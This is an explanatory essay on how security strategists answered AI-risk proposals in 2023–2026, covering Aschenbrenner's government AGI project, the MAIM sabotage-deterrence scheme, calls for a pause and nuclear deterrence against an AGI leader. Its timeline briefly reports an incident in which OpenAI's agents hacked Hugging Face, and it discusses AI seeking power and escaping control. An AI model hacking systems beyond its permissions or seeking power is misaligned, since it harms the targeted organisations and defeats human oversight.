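# How professional strategists answered the AI-risk community's proposals for national strategy, 2023–2026

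## The proposals, the critics and the terms of the argument

Between 2023 and 2026, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence began telling governments what to do about it. One writer asked for a worldwide ban on training the biggest AI systems, backed by military force. Another predicted and argued for an American government effort like the Manhattan Project. Three authors suggested that the great powers threaten to sabotage one another's AI programmes, and many people in and out of government said that the United States had to build the most powerful systems before China did. These proposals belong to grand strategy, a state's overall plan for using military, economic and diplomatic means to ensure its long-term security, and some professional strategists wrote responses to them.

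"AI-risk community" is a loose name for the researchers, institutes and writers whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Some want to race to build it, some want to deter rivals from building it, and some want to stop its development. The strategists who answered them are scholars and analysts trained in international relations, deterrence, arms control or military affairs.

Much of the dispute is over how capable AI will become, and how fast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow once AI does the work of improving AI. If one happened inside a single country, that country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.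 Estimates of the timing vary widely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

Even the word superintelligence is in dispute. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. Fearon's question is a reason to doubt confident accounts of what a superintelligence could do to a submarine fleet, but a much weaker reason to think the danger is small.

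### Four families of proposal

On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which he published in *Time* the same day, became the best-known call for a ban. It demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a limit on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), and a readiness to bomb data centres that broke the moratorium.

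Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. In its chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project, which he compares to the Manhattan Project. He says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option, and many readers have taken the chapter as advice.

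In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, the paper starts from the premise that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases. The paper proposes a system of deterrence based on this incentive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

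The race argument, which has no single author, is roughly that whoever reaches AGI first may soon have superintelligence, that superintelligence may bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States must be first because nobody in Washington could accept China holding that advantage. In the chapter summary posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He adds that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down at the dangerous moment and use some of that lead for safety. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, presents that recommendation as part of a growing call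 for government involvement, and dates the idea's entry into the mainstream to Aschenbrenner's essay. By July 2025 the Trump administration had an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

China may not be in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that people and firms associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were. They add that the United States has not consistently acted that way either, since it has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They rightly limit their claim about China to its public conduct, because a state with a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

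### Who answered, and from where

RAND, a non-profit research organisation with a long history in American defence policy, has been the most active venue for this debate. In September 2025 its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five papers. Strategists wrote four of them: Sarah Kreps of Cornell, Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND, and Jane Vaynman of Johns Hopkins with Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote the fifth. The editors let each author define AGI, and even "racing", so two contributors who disagree about AGI may have different systems in mind.

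Mueller also wrote a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. Other critics worked at universities, among them Rendall, a scholar of international relations who wrote with two philosophers. Some of the earliest replies appeared in policy journals. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) answered Aschenbrenner in *Lawfare* within two months, arguing that the assumptions behind his forecast of AGI by 2027 needed more scrutiny.

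The strategists are often more open to speed than the AI specialists. In the RAND and Penn volume, Kreps, an international-relations scholar, thinks a faster and more transparent race might make the world safer, because the long, murky period before AGI invites miscalculation. Brundage, an AI researcher, thinks the pace is itself dangerous, because rivalry rewards firms and countries that cut corners. Graham Allison of Harvard, well known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis, has written that the United States "can compete—and win".

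Some of the sharpest attacks on each proposal came from inside the AI-risk community. Much of that community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good, and Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that Aschenbrenner himself has roots there. When someone posted long extracts from Yudkowsky's article on the movement's forum, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter who professed to be "genuinely frightened of AGI" called the idea of bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. The commenter argued that anyone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky (above 99%, on the commenter's reading) should accept a much higher risk of nuclear war to prevent it, but that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 20%, as the commenter did, should find the plan insane. A later post, *AI Pause Will Likely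 Backfire*, objected that people who study how to align AI with human intentions need capable systems to study, and that they had achieved little before 2020, when there were none.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, responds to *Situational Awareness* using securitisation theory, which comes from academic security studies. The theory holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security when people with authority successfully present it as a threat to survival, which then legitimises extraordinary measures. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and 6 of "humanity", and warns that his framing could bring about the race he claims only to predict. The word counts are crude evidence, but the warning does not depend on them. In April 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reply to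 MAIM, and nine days later David Abecassis of MIRI published a list of changes the scheme would need.

The strategists and the AI-risk community also overlap in funding and personnel. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative discloses gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others close to the AI-risk community. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts Jason Matheny, then RAND's chief executive, among the community's affiliates.

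### The strategists' vocabulary

Most of the strategists' working ideas date from the Cold War. Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look unlikely to succeed or by threatening a punishment that would outweigh the gains. NATO practiced the first kind, deterrence by denial, when it kept armies in West Germany that a Soviet invasion would have had to fight through. It also relied on deterrence by punishment, through the United States' threat to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

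Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, applies both denial and punishment to deterring attacks on AGI programmes. A government can deny an attacker success by hardening and concealing its facilities, or it can threaten to retaliate. He regards punishment as less reliable, because a missile strike on a data centre is easy to attribute but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination may not be. He also allows for an approach without threats, in which a state offers transparency or shared technology so that its rival prefers the status quo. Whereas Mueller wants to deter attacks on AI projects, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in their MAIM proposal, want the prospect of attack to deter the projects themselves.

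A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. The United States gained a very secure one from 1960, when submarines that the Soviet Union could not find began patrolling with Polaris missiles. Once both superpowers had this capability, neither could hope to disarm the other and escape retaliation. According to the thesis of the nuclear revolution, such mutual vulnerability makes it nearly impossible to conquer a nuclear state, whatever the balance of other forces. Much of the dispute over decisive strategic advantage is about whether superintelligence would end this mutual vulnerability, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might and Fearon thinks it would not.

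A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack hits a rival who is about to strike. American officials considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but let the test go ahead. Israel carried one out in 1981, when its jets destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* cited that raid as evidence that a state can bomb a dangerous facility without starting a war. Another replied that the raid had pitted a nuclear power against a country with no nuclear weapons.

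Rendall and colleagues make the same point about the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a visible intelligence explosion in one country might provoke the other to take a similar risk. Mueller adds that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close to a disarming first strike has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

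In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a missile shield around Moscow. American planners thought a country might want such a shield before starting a war, and partly for that reason they put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm the shield. Both sides ended up facing a larger threat. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI may make the dilemma worse because it can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments can reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. They fear that American talk of a race could push China into one.

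Realism, finally, is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by power and insecurity in a world without a common authority. Realists like to cite Richard Nixon's 1972 trip to Beijing. Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, but he met Mao Zedong because both men feared the Soviet Union more than they disliked each other. Realists tend to doubt treaties that require states to give up a source of power on trust. Aschenbrenner calls his own position "AGI Realism", but the resemblance is partial, because he proposes a programme for American leadership while academic realists try to explain how any state behaves. The AI-risk community's central worry is a closer parallel. Its theorists expect an advanced AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and Rendall and colleagues observe that this resembles what one branch of realism has long said about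 states.

### Timeline, 2023–2026

- 29 March 2023: An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the largest models. On the same day *Time* publishes Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite one.
- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a programme to race to AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases R1, a model that comes close to the leading American ones.
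- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*. Critics from the AI-risk community reply in April.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes *Winning the Race*.
- September 2025: RAND and Perry World House publish the papers by Kreps and colleagues.
- July 2026: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the newer calls for international limits.
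- August 2026: OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publish reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
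- 10 November 2026: Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen the following week will take the dialogue forward. The Straits Times (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, reports that he expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they have agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

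## The call for a government AGI project on the Manhattan model

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on a chain of forecasts. Anyone who rejects an early one has little reason to support the project, although one step in the argument, that American laboratories have poor security, does not depend on the others.

The argument begins in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, with the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). The compute behind the leading models had been roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, had added roughly another tripling a year. Aschenbrenner combines the two as "effective compute", which he expects to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He adds gains from "unhobbling", his word for fixes that make a raw model more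 useful, such as giving it tools. In his comparison, growth on that scale had already taken models from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-school student's, and another such jump would produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He acknowledges that developers were running out of text to train on but expects them to find a way round this, partly because people in the industry were confident that they would.

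AI research matters more to the argument than other jobs because software can do all of it, with no robots or laboratory benches. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, where a leading laboratory employs a few hundred. He expects them to fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one, rather than speed it up a millionfold, because they would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. Superintelligence would then follow by about 2030. He also repeats a friend's objection, which he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard, that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but add little to what the leading laboratories achieve. If the reason is that academics lack chips, 100 million automated researchers might disappoint too.

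*The Free World Must Prevail* bases its military argument on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival, because superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years. But the coalition won with tanks, aircraft and guided bombs that its armed forces had already bought in quantity and trained with for years. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that stage too, so his argument also depends on this forecast.

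The risk of theft is another argument for a government project. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner notes that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security in the industry, admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights if it made that its top priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security, and that only something like a government project could reduce the odds to below 10%. A government can vet staff, imprison leakers and call on the National Security Agency. But government security can also fail, and Aschenbrenner's own list of successful foreign espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

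Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should control a weapon of this kind, and that competing companies will not slow down together at a dangerous moment. The project he expects in Situational Awareness is looser than the Manhattan label suggests. The laboratories and cloud companies would "voluntarily" enter a joint venture with the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies would join, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and other countries would get peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

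The forum essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds all of Aschenbrenner's premises believable (the scale-up, AGI at the end of it, and its military importance) but denies that the project must follow. A government could instead impose military-grade security on private laboratories and lend them its own expertise. Aschenbrenner's answer is that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for any regulator, but this makes his case for the project depend entirely on such an explosion.

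### The Commission and the Gladstone report

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024, less than six months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. The USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) restates the Commission's mandate, which is to report on the security implications of trade and economic relations with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the AGI programme came first among the report's 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence supplies, so that its orders would be filled before almost all others.

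The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains" (Washington Times, 2024). The definition also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most people in the field would call that superintelligence, so the Commission was asking for more than "AGI" usually means.

Two commissioners explained their thinking in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, wanted the United States to move first. He had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than China's. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried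 more about complacency than about light regulation. A third commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued elsewhere that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

The report, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, describes the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That is a reason to compete in technology generally, but it is not evidence that China had an AGI programme. Defence planners often prepare for surprises they can't document, which is sensible when the preparation carries little risk. A crash programme carries more risk because a rival may read it as a bid for dominance.

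Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI worked out what such a programme would need. They spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory researchers. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They also found that data centres rely on Chinese components which China could rig for spying or sabotage, and that replacing these would take years. They argue that the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure. They describe a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China copies its work, sabotages the company and completes the superintelligence in China.

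The claim of penetration is hard to check. The Harrises cite public cases, among them a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but their most alarming testimony comes from anonymous witnesses, and they redacted parts of the published text. They acknowledge that nobody may be able to control a superintelligence, and write that this should be a huge factor in American strategy. They also want the project to disrupt rival programmes from the start, which would give officials in Beijing reason to see it as a threat even if it never produced a superintelligence.

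Some military writers accept the goal. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the AGI race and avoid the existential risks it would still face after winning.

### Doubts about the forecast and the finish line

Kannegieter disputed the forecast, arguing that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, that high-quality public text might run out around 2028, and that a system which invents facts can't do research on its own. He noted that the word "hallucination" appears only once in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect a 50% chance of automating work like their own until 2060.

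Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning on which people average 84%, and he offered this as proof that models could not generalise. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%. Hendrycks made a narrower objection when *Situational Awareness* came out, arguing that Aschenbrenner had overestimated how fast algorithms improve and that at the real rate nobody should expect an intelligence explosion.

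Kannegieter's policy argument has lasted better because it does not depend on what models can do. He argues that leaders who think the next three years will decide their country's survival can justify almost anything, and cites the red scares and the domino theory that helped take the United States into Vietnam. He points out that nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers could slow AI safety research. If AGI is a decade further off, governments have time to build trust and researchers have time to solve some of the technical problems, so there is no excuse for desperate measures. He also mentions that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

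The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had a different objection. Its *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), which first appeared on the website Just Security, argues that the Manhattan analogy directs governments to the wrong goal. Building a nuclear bomb and landing on the moon had clear endpoints, whereas AI is a long effort to build tools and get them into classrooms, factories and armed forces. The country that gains most may not be the one that trains the best model first, so American models outscoring China's DeepSeek on benchmarks would not settle the contest.

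This describes AI well so far, but it assumes what Aschenbrenner disputes. He claims that the leader will pull away once AI research is automated, which would make that threshold something like a finish line. CNAS's case holds if no such threshold exists, or if crossing it gives a smaller or slower advantage than he thinks.

### Whether the project would provoke what it fears

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's main premises, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but argue that these count against his proposal. A rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would expect subjugation if it waited, so it could reasonably choose sabotage or even war. The race would also leave little time to make the systems safe. And if the United States avoided both disasters and won,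 the people running the project would hold more power than courts or elections could check.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner about how governments would rank the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so neither can trust a promise of restraint. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and races only because it fears that the other will.

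For example, suppose a government values winning at 100, mutual restraint at 60, and war or loss of control at 0. Racing alone beats restraint only if the government thinks it has a better than 60% chance of avoiding both disasters. So a government that puts its chances at 80% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts them at 40% is in a trust dilemma.

Aschenbrenner partly agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the danger. He thinks a neck-and-neck race would be terrifying, so he wants a lead of a year or two. He rejects a treaty because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding for either side. Katzke and Futerman's premises imply that a bigger lead would give the rival more reason to strike before the lead grows further.

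Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach a similar verdict in *Superintelligence Strategy*, although they want the United States to compete hard. They argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals would not act on the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on, and they expect hostile countermeasures. The Harrises think the project might need a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and that would make it hard to hide.

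This objection has a weakness. If the premises are right, private American companies on the verge of superintelligence threaten China just as much as a government project would. Nationalising the work would remove any doubt about its purpose, which may frighten Beijing more, but it would also give Beijing one party to bargain with instead of several companies. Neither *The Manhattan Trap* nor *Superintelligence Strategy* settles which effect would be larger, and I doubt that anyone could in advance.

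*Against Aschenbrenner* applies the same worry to the essay itself. Under the securitisation theory the paper relies on, the essay could have this effect only if people with authority adopted its account of the threat. The Commission's recommendation looks like an example, but no public evidence shows that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The rivalry is also older than his essay, since the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months earlier.

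The critique is more persuasive about what Aschenbrenner's framing leaves out. An official who first hears of superintelligence as a contest with China may later find it harder to see it as a danger both countries share. Aschenbrenner would say that China's leaders will see the stakes for themselves once AI companies' revenues and capabilities have grown enough, regardless of what people in San Francisco write.

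### Whether China is racing

The project's advocates disagree about this. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party probably had not yet grasped what AGI meant, and he ranked China's best models with second-tier American ones. His case rests on what he expects to happen once the party grasps it. He argued that China could make adequate chips at home, steal the algorithms, and outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has.

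Ten months later the Harrises wrote that the race was already on. Their main evidence was China's announcement of about $250 billion in infrastructure investment, adjusted for local prices, which they said "could be viewed as" the start of a national superintelligence strategy. China could also be building data centres without such a strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction, and China's best-known AI policy fits his view better than the Harrises'. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life.

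Some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, as OpenAI is. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path through AGI to superintelligence. It is much less clear whether the state is backing them with a crash programme.

The events of 2026 do not settle whether China is sprinting for AGI. Beijing agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence, and if Bessent is right, the two governments will exchange methods for testing models. A state that believed it was a few months from either dominance or subjection would have little reason to do that. But a government can hold talks without giving up much, and as Rendall and colleagues pointed out, a secret programme would look the same from outside as no programme. The evidence favours the view that China has been competing in AI without a national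 sprint for AGI. It does not rule out a change of course, and an American project would be an obvious reason for one.

### The original project and the proposed one

The first Manhattan Project also began as a race. In 1942, American and British scientists had good reason to fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team searched captured German laboratories and found that the German effort had never come close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Advocates of a new project rarely discuss what would stop it if China proved to be far behind.

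The Manhattan Project was kept secret even from senior members of the government. As vice president, Harry Truman did not know what it was building, and the war secretary briefed a handful of congressional leaders only in 1944, when he needed their help to fund it. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949.

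Even with Fuchs's documents, the Soviets needed years to build the reactors and factories that make plutonium, whereas stolen model weights would be ready to run. In that respect AI is easier to steal than the bomb, as Aschenbrenner says. Yet his 100 million automated researchers need tens of millions of chips, so a thief with a tenth of the chips would get about a tenth of the researchers. His fear of theft therefore depends on his other claim, that China can match American computing power.

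One AI venture has already drawn commitments on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The wartime project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money. At its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP, a share that would now come to about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares that figure with the yearly commitments to Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI, which were about the same size. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions, and envisions a single computing cluster costing a trillion dollars, around thirty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole bomb project.

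The Manhattan Project had a simpler goal. Its physicists knew what they were trying to build, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that they had built it. No comparable test exists for AGI, and the Commission's own definition shifts from human-level ability to something well beyond it.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI project may be who had the knowledge at the start. In 1939 it was a few academic physicists, who needed government money and at first got very little. Aschenbrenner recounts that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research, and that the full effort began only in December 1941. No company had a bomb business to protect. Kuiken is right that the wartime project ran on contracts with industry, but those companies worked on something they did not own and could not sell. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford,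 took a fee of one dollar. A government that wanted an AGI project now would have to ask companies for their main product and the staff and chips that make it.

The B-29 bomber programme, which Aschenbrenner mentions, fits his proposal better than the Manhattan Project does. It cost more than the atomic bomb, and Boeing, a private company, designed the plane for the military and later used what it had learned to build airliners.

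### What governments have done since

The American government has helped AI companies build and has bought from them, but it has not taken them over. Donald Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, but the money was private. *Winning the Race*, the administration's plan of July 2025, concentrated on removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres and exporting American AI. In June and July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. This is far less than the companies spend themselves, and the contracts buy military uses of AI without giving the government control over how the companies develop it.

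In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It does not set a goal of reaching AGI before China.

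In autumn 2026, private companies were still making the leading American models. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge between late 2026 and 2028, so his prediction could still come true.

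## Whether the first state to build AGI could dominate a nuclear-armed rival

Aschenbrenner and his critics Katzke and Futerman all assume that the owner of superintelligence could overpower every other state. James Fearon disagrees, arguing in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain too dangerous to conquer, even for a rival with AGI and a long lead. If he is right, a state that came second would have much less to fear than advocates of racing assume.

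### What dominance might consist of

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race rests on the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was neither overwhelming nor enduring. The United States had few bombs, the monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin during it.

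Mueller had already broken the expectation into parts in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). As Mueller restates it, advocates have claimed that AGI could give a state four capabilities, all of them hypothetical:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot protect themselves against;
- strategic defences that make it invulnerable, above all to a large nuclear strike;
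- economic growth fast enough to change the international distribution of power;
- tools of information control that can manipulate a rival's political system.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, gave a broader list of five national security problems in a February 2025 paper. AGI might suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, create artificial agents that threaten global security, or make relations between states less stable. Mitre drew on that paper when he testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

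Of the problems on that list, only wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power could justify a race. Fearon thinks neither is likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, and about propaganda that destroys people's trust in one another.

### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to conquer

Fearon follows Thomas Schelling, who argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the important change nuclear weapons made was in the order of events in war, rather than the size of the explosions. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so a country that is losing on the battlefield can still inflict terrible harm on the winner.

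Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny beside theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak needed a great power to rescue it, as China rescued North Korea in 1950. Now its own nuclear weapons deter invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it depose the Kim family or stop it from building bombs. Fearon concludes that if an overwhelming lead in wealth and arms can't give the United States control of North Korea, the extra wealth and arms that AGI might bring would not give it control of China.

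It is hard to tell from North Korea whether nuclear weapons deter invasion, because nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. As Fearon notes, this was partly because Seoul lies within range of its conventional weapons. North Korea is stronger evidence that a nuclear-armed state can resist coercion, since it has kept its bombs despite decades of US sanctions, threats and summits.

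Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or even using a few nuclear weapons. The side that cares more about the prize can outbid a stronger opponent. For example, NATO's conventional forces are far stronger than Russia's, but NATO kept its troops out of Ukraine after 2022, largely because its governments feared a nuclear war. Russia's threats did much less to stop weapons deliveries, since few people believed Moscow would start a nuclear war over a shipment of tanks.

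A state with AGI would enter this kind of auction with better conventional forces, but its cities would still be at risk. Fearon allows that nuclear powers could fight each other. He thinks the danger of nuclear war grows with how much both sides care about the dispute, and he names Taiwan and Kashmir among the places where they might care enough to fight.

### The disarming strike

AGI could end this vulnerability if it let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. Strategists call this a "splendid" first strike. Fearon points out that the attacker would have to find and hit several submarines, a fleet of mobile launchers, bombers that may already be in the air and buried stores of spare weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody had rehearsed in full.

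Fearon argues that even if an AGI broke into a rival's command system and stopped the order to launch, the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the system. States already keep much of their nuclear systems disconnected from outside networks, and a state that feared AGI would do so more strictly.

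The technical argument behind Fearon's doubts comes from Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. His 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty* examines whether AI could make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Much of his answer concerns sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is.

Mobile missile launchers are hard to track partly because there are so many ways to match the trucks in one satellite image to those in the next. If one pass shows ten trucks in a region and the next shows ten trucks in different places, there are about 3.6 million possible matchings. With 20 trucks, there are more than two billion billion. Software can rule out most of them because a truck can only drive so far in an hour. But a defender can make the matching ambiguous again by using tunnels, cloudy weather, dummy launchers and real launchers that look like ordinary trucks.

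According to Fearon, Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science make it certain that AGI could not solve this problem well enough for a splendid first strike. Geist suspects quantum computers would fail too. In a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, he and Alvin Moon look more generally at how physics and computational complexity limit any machine.

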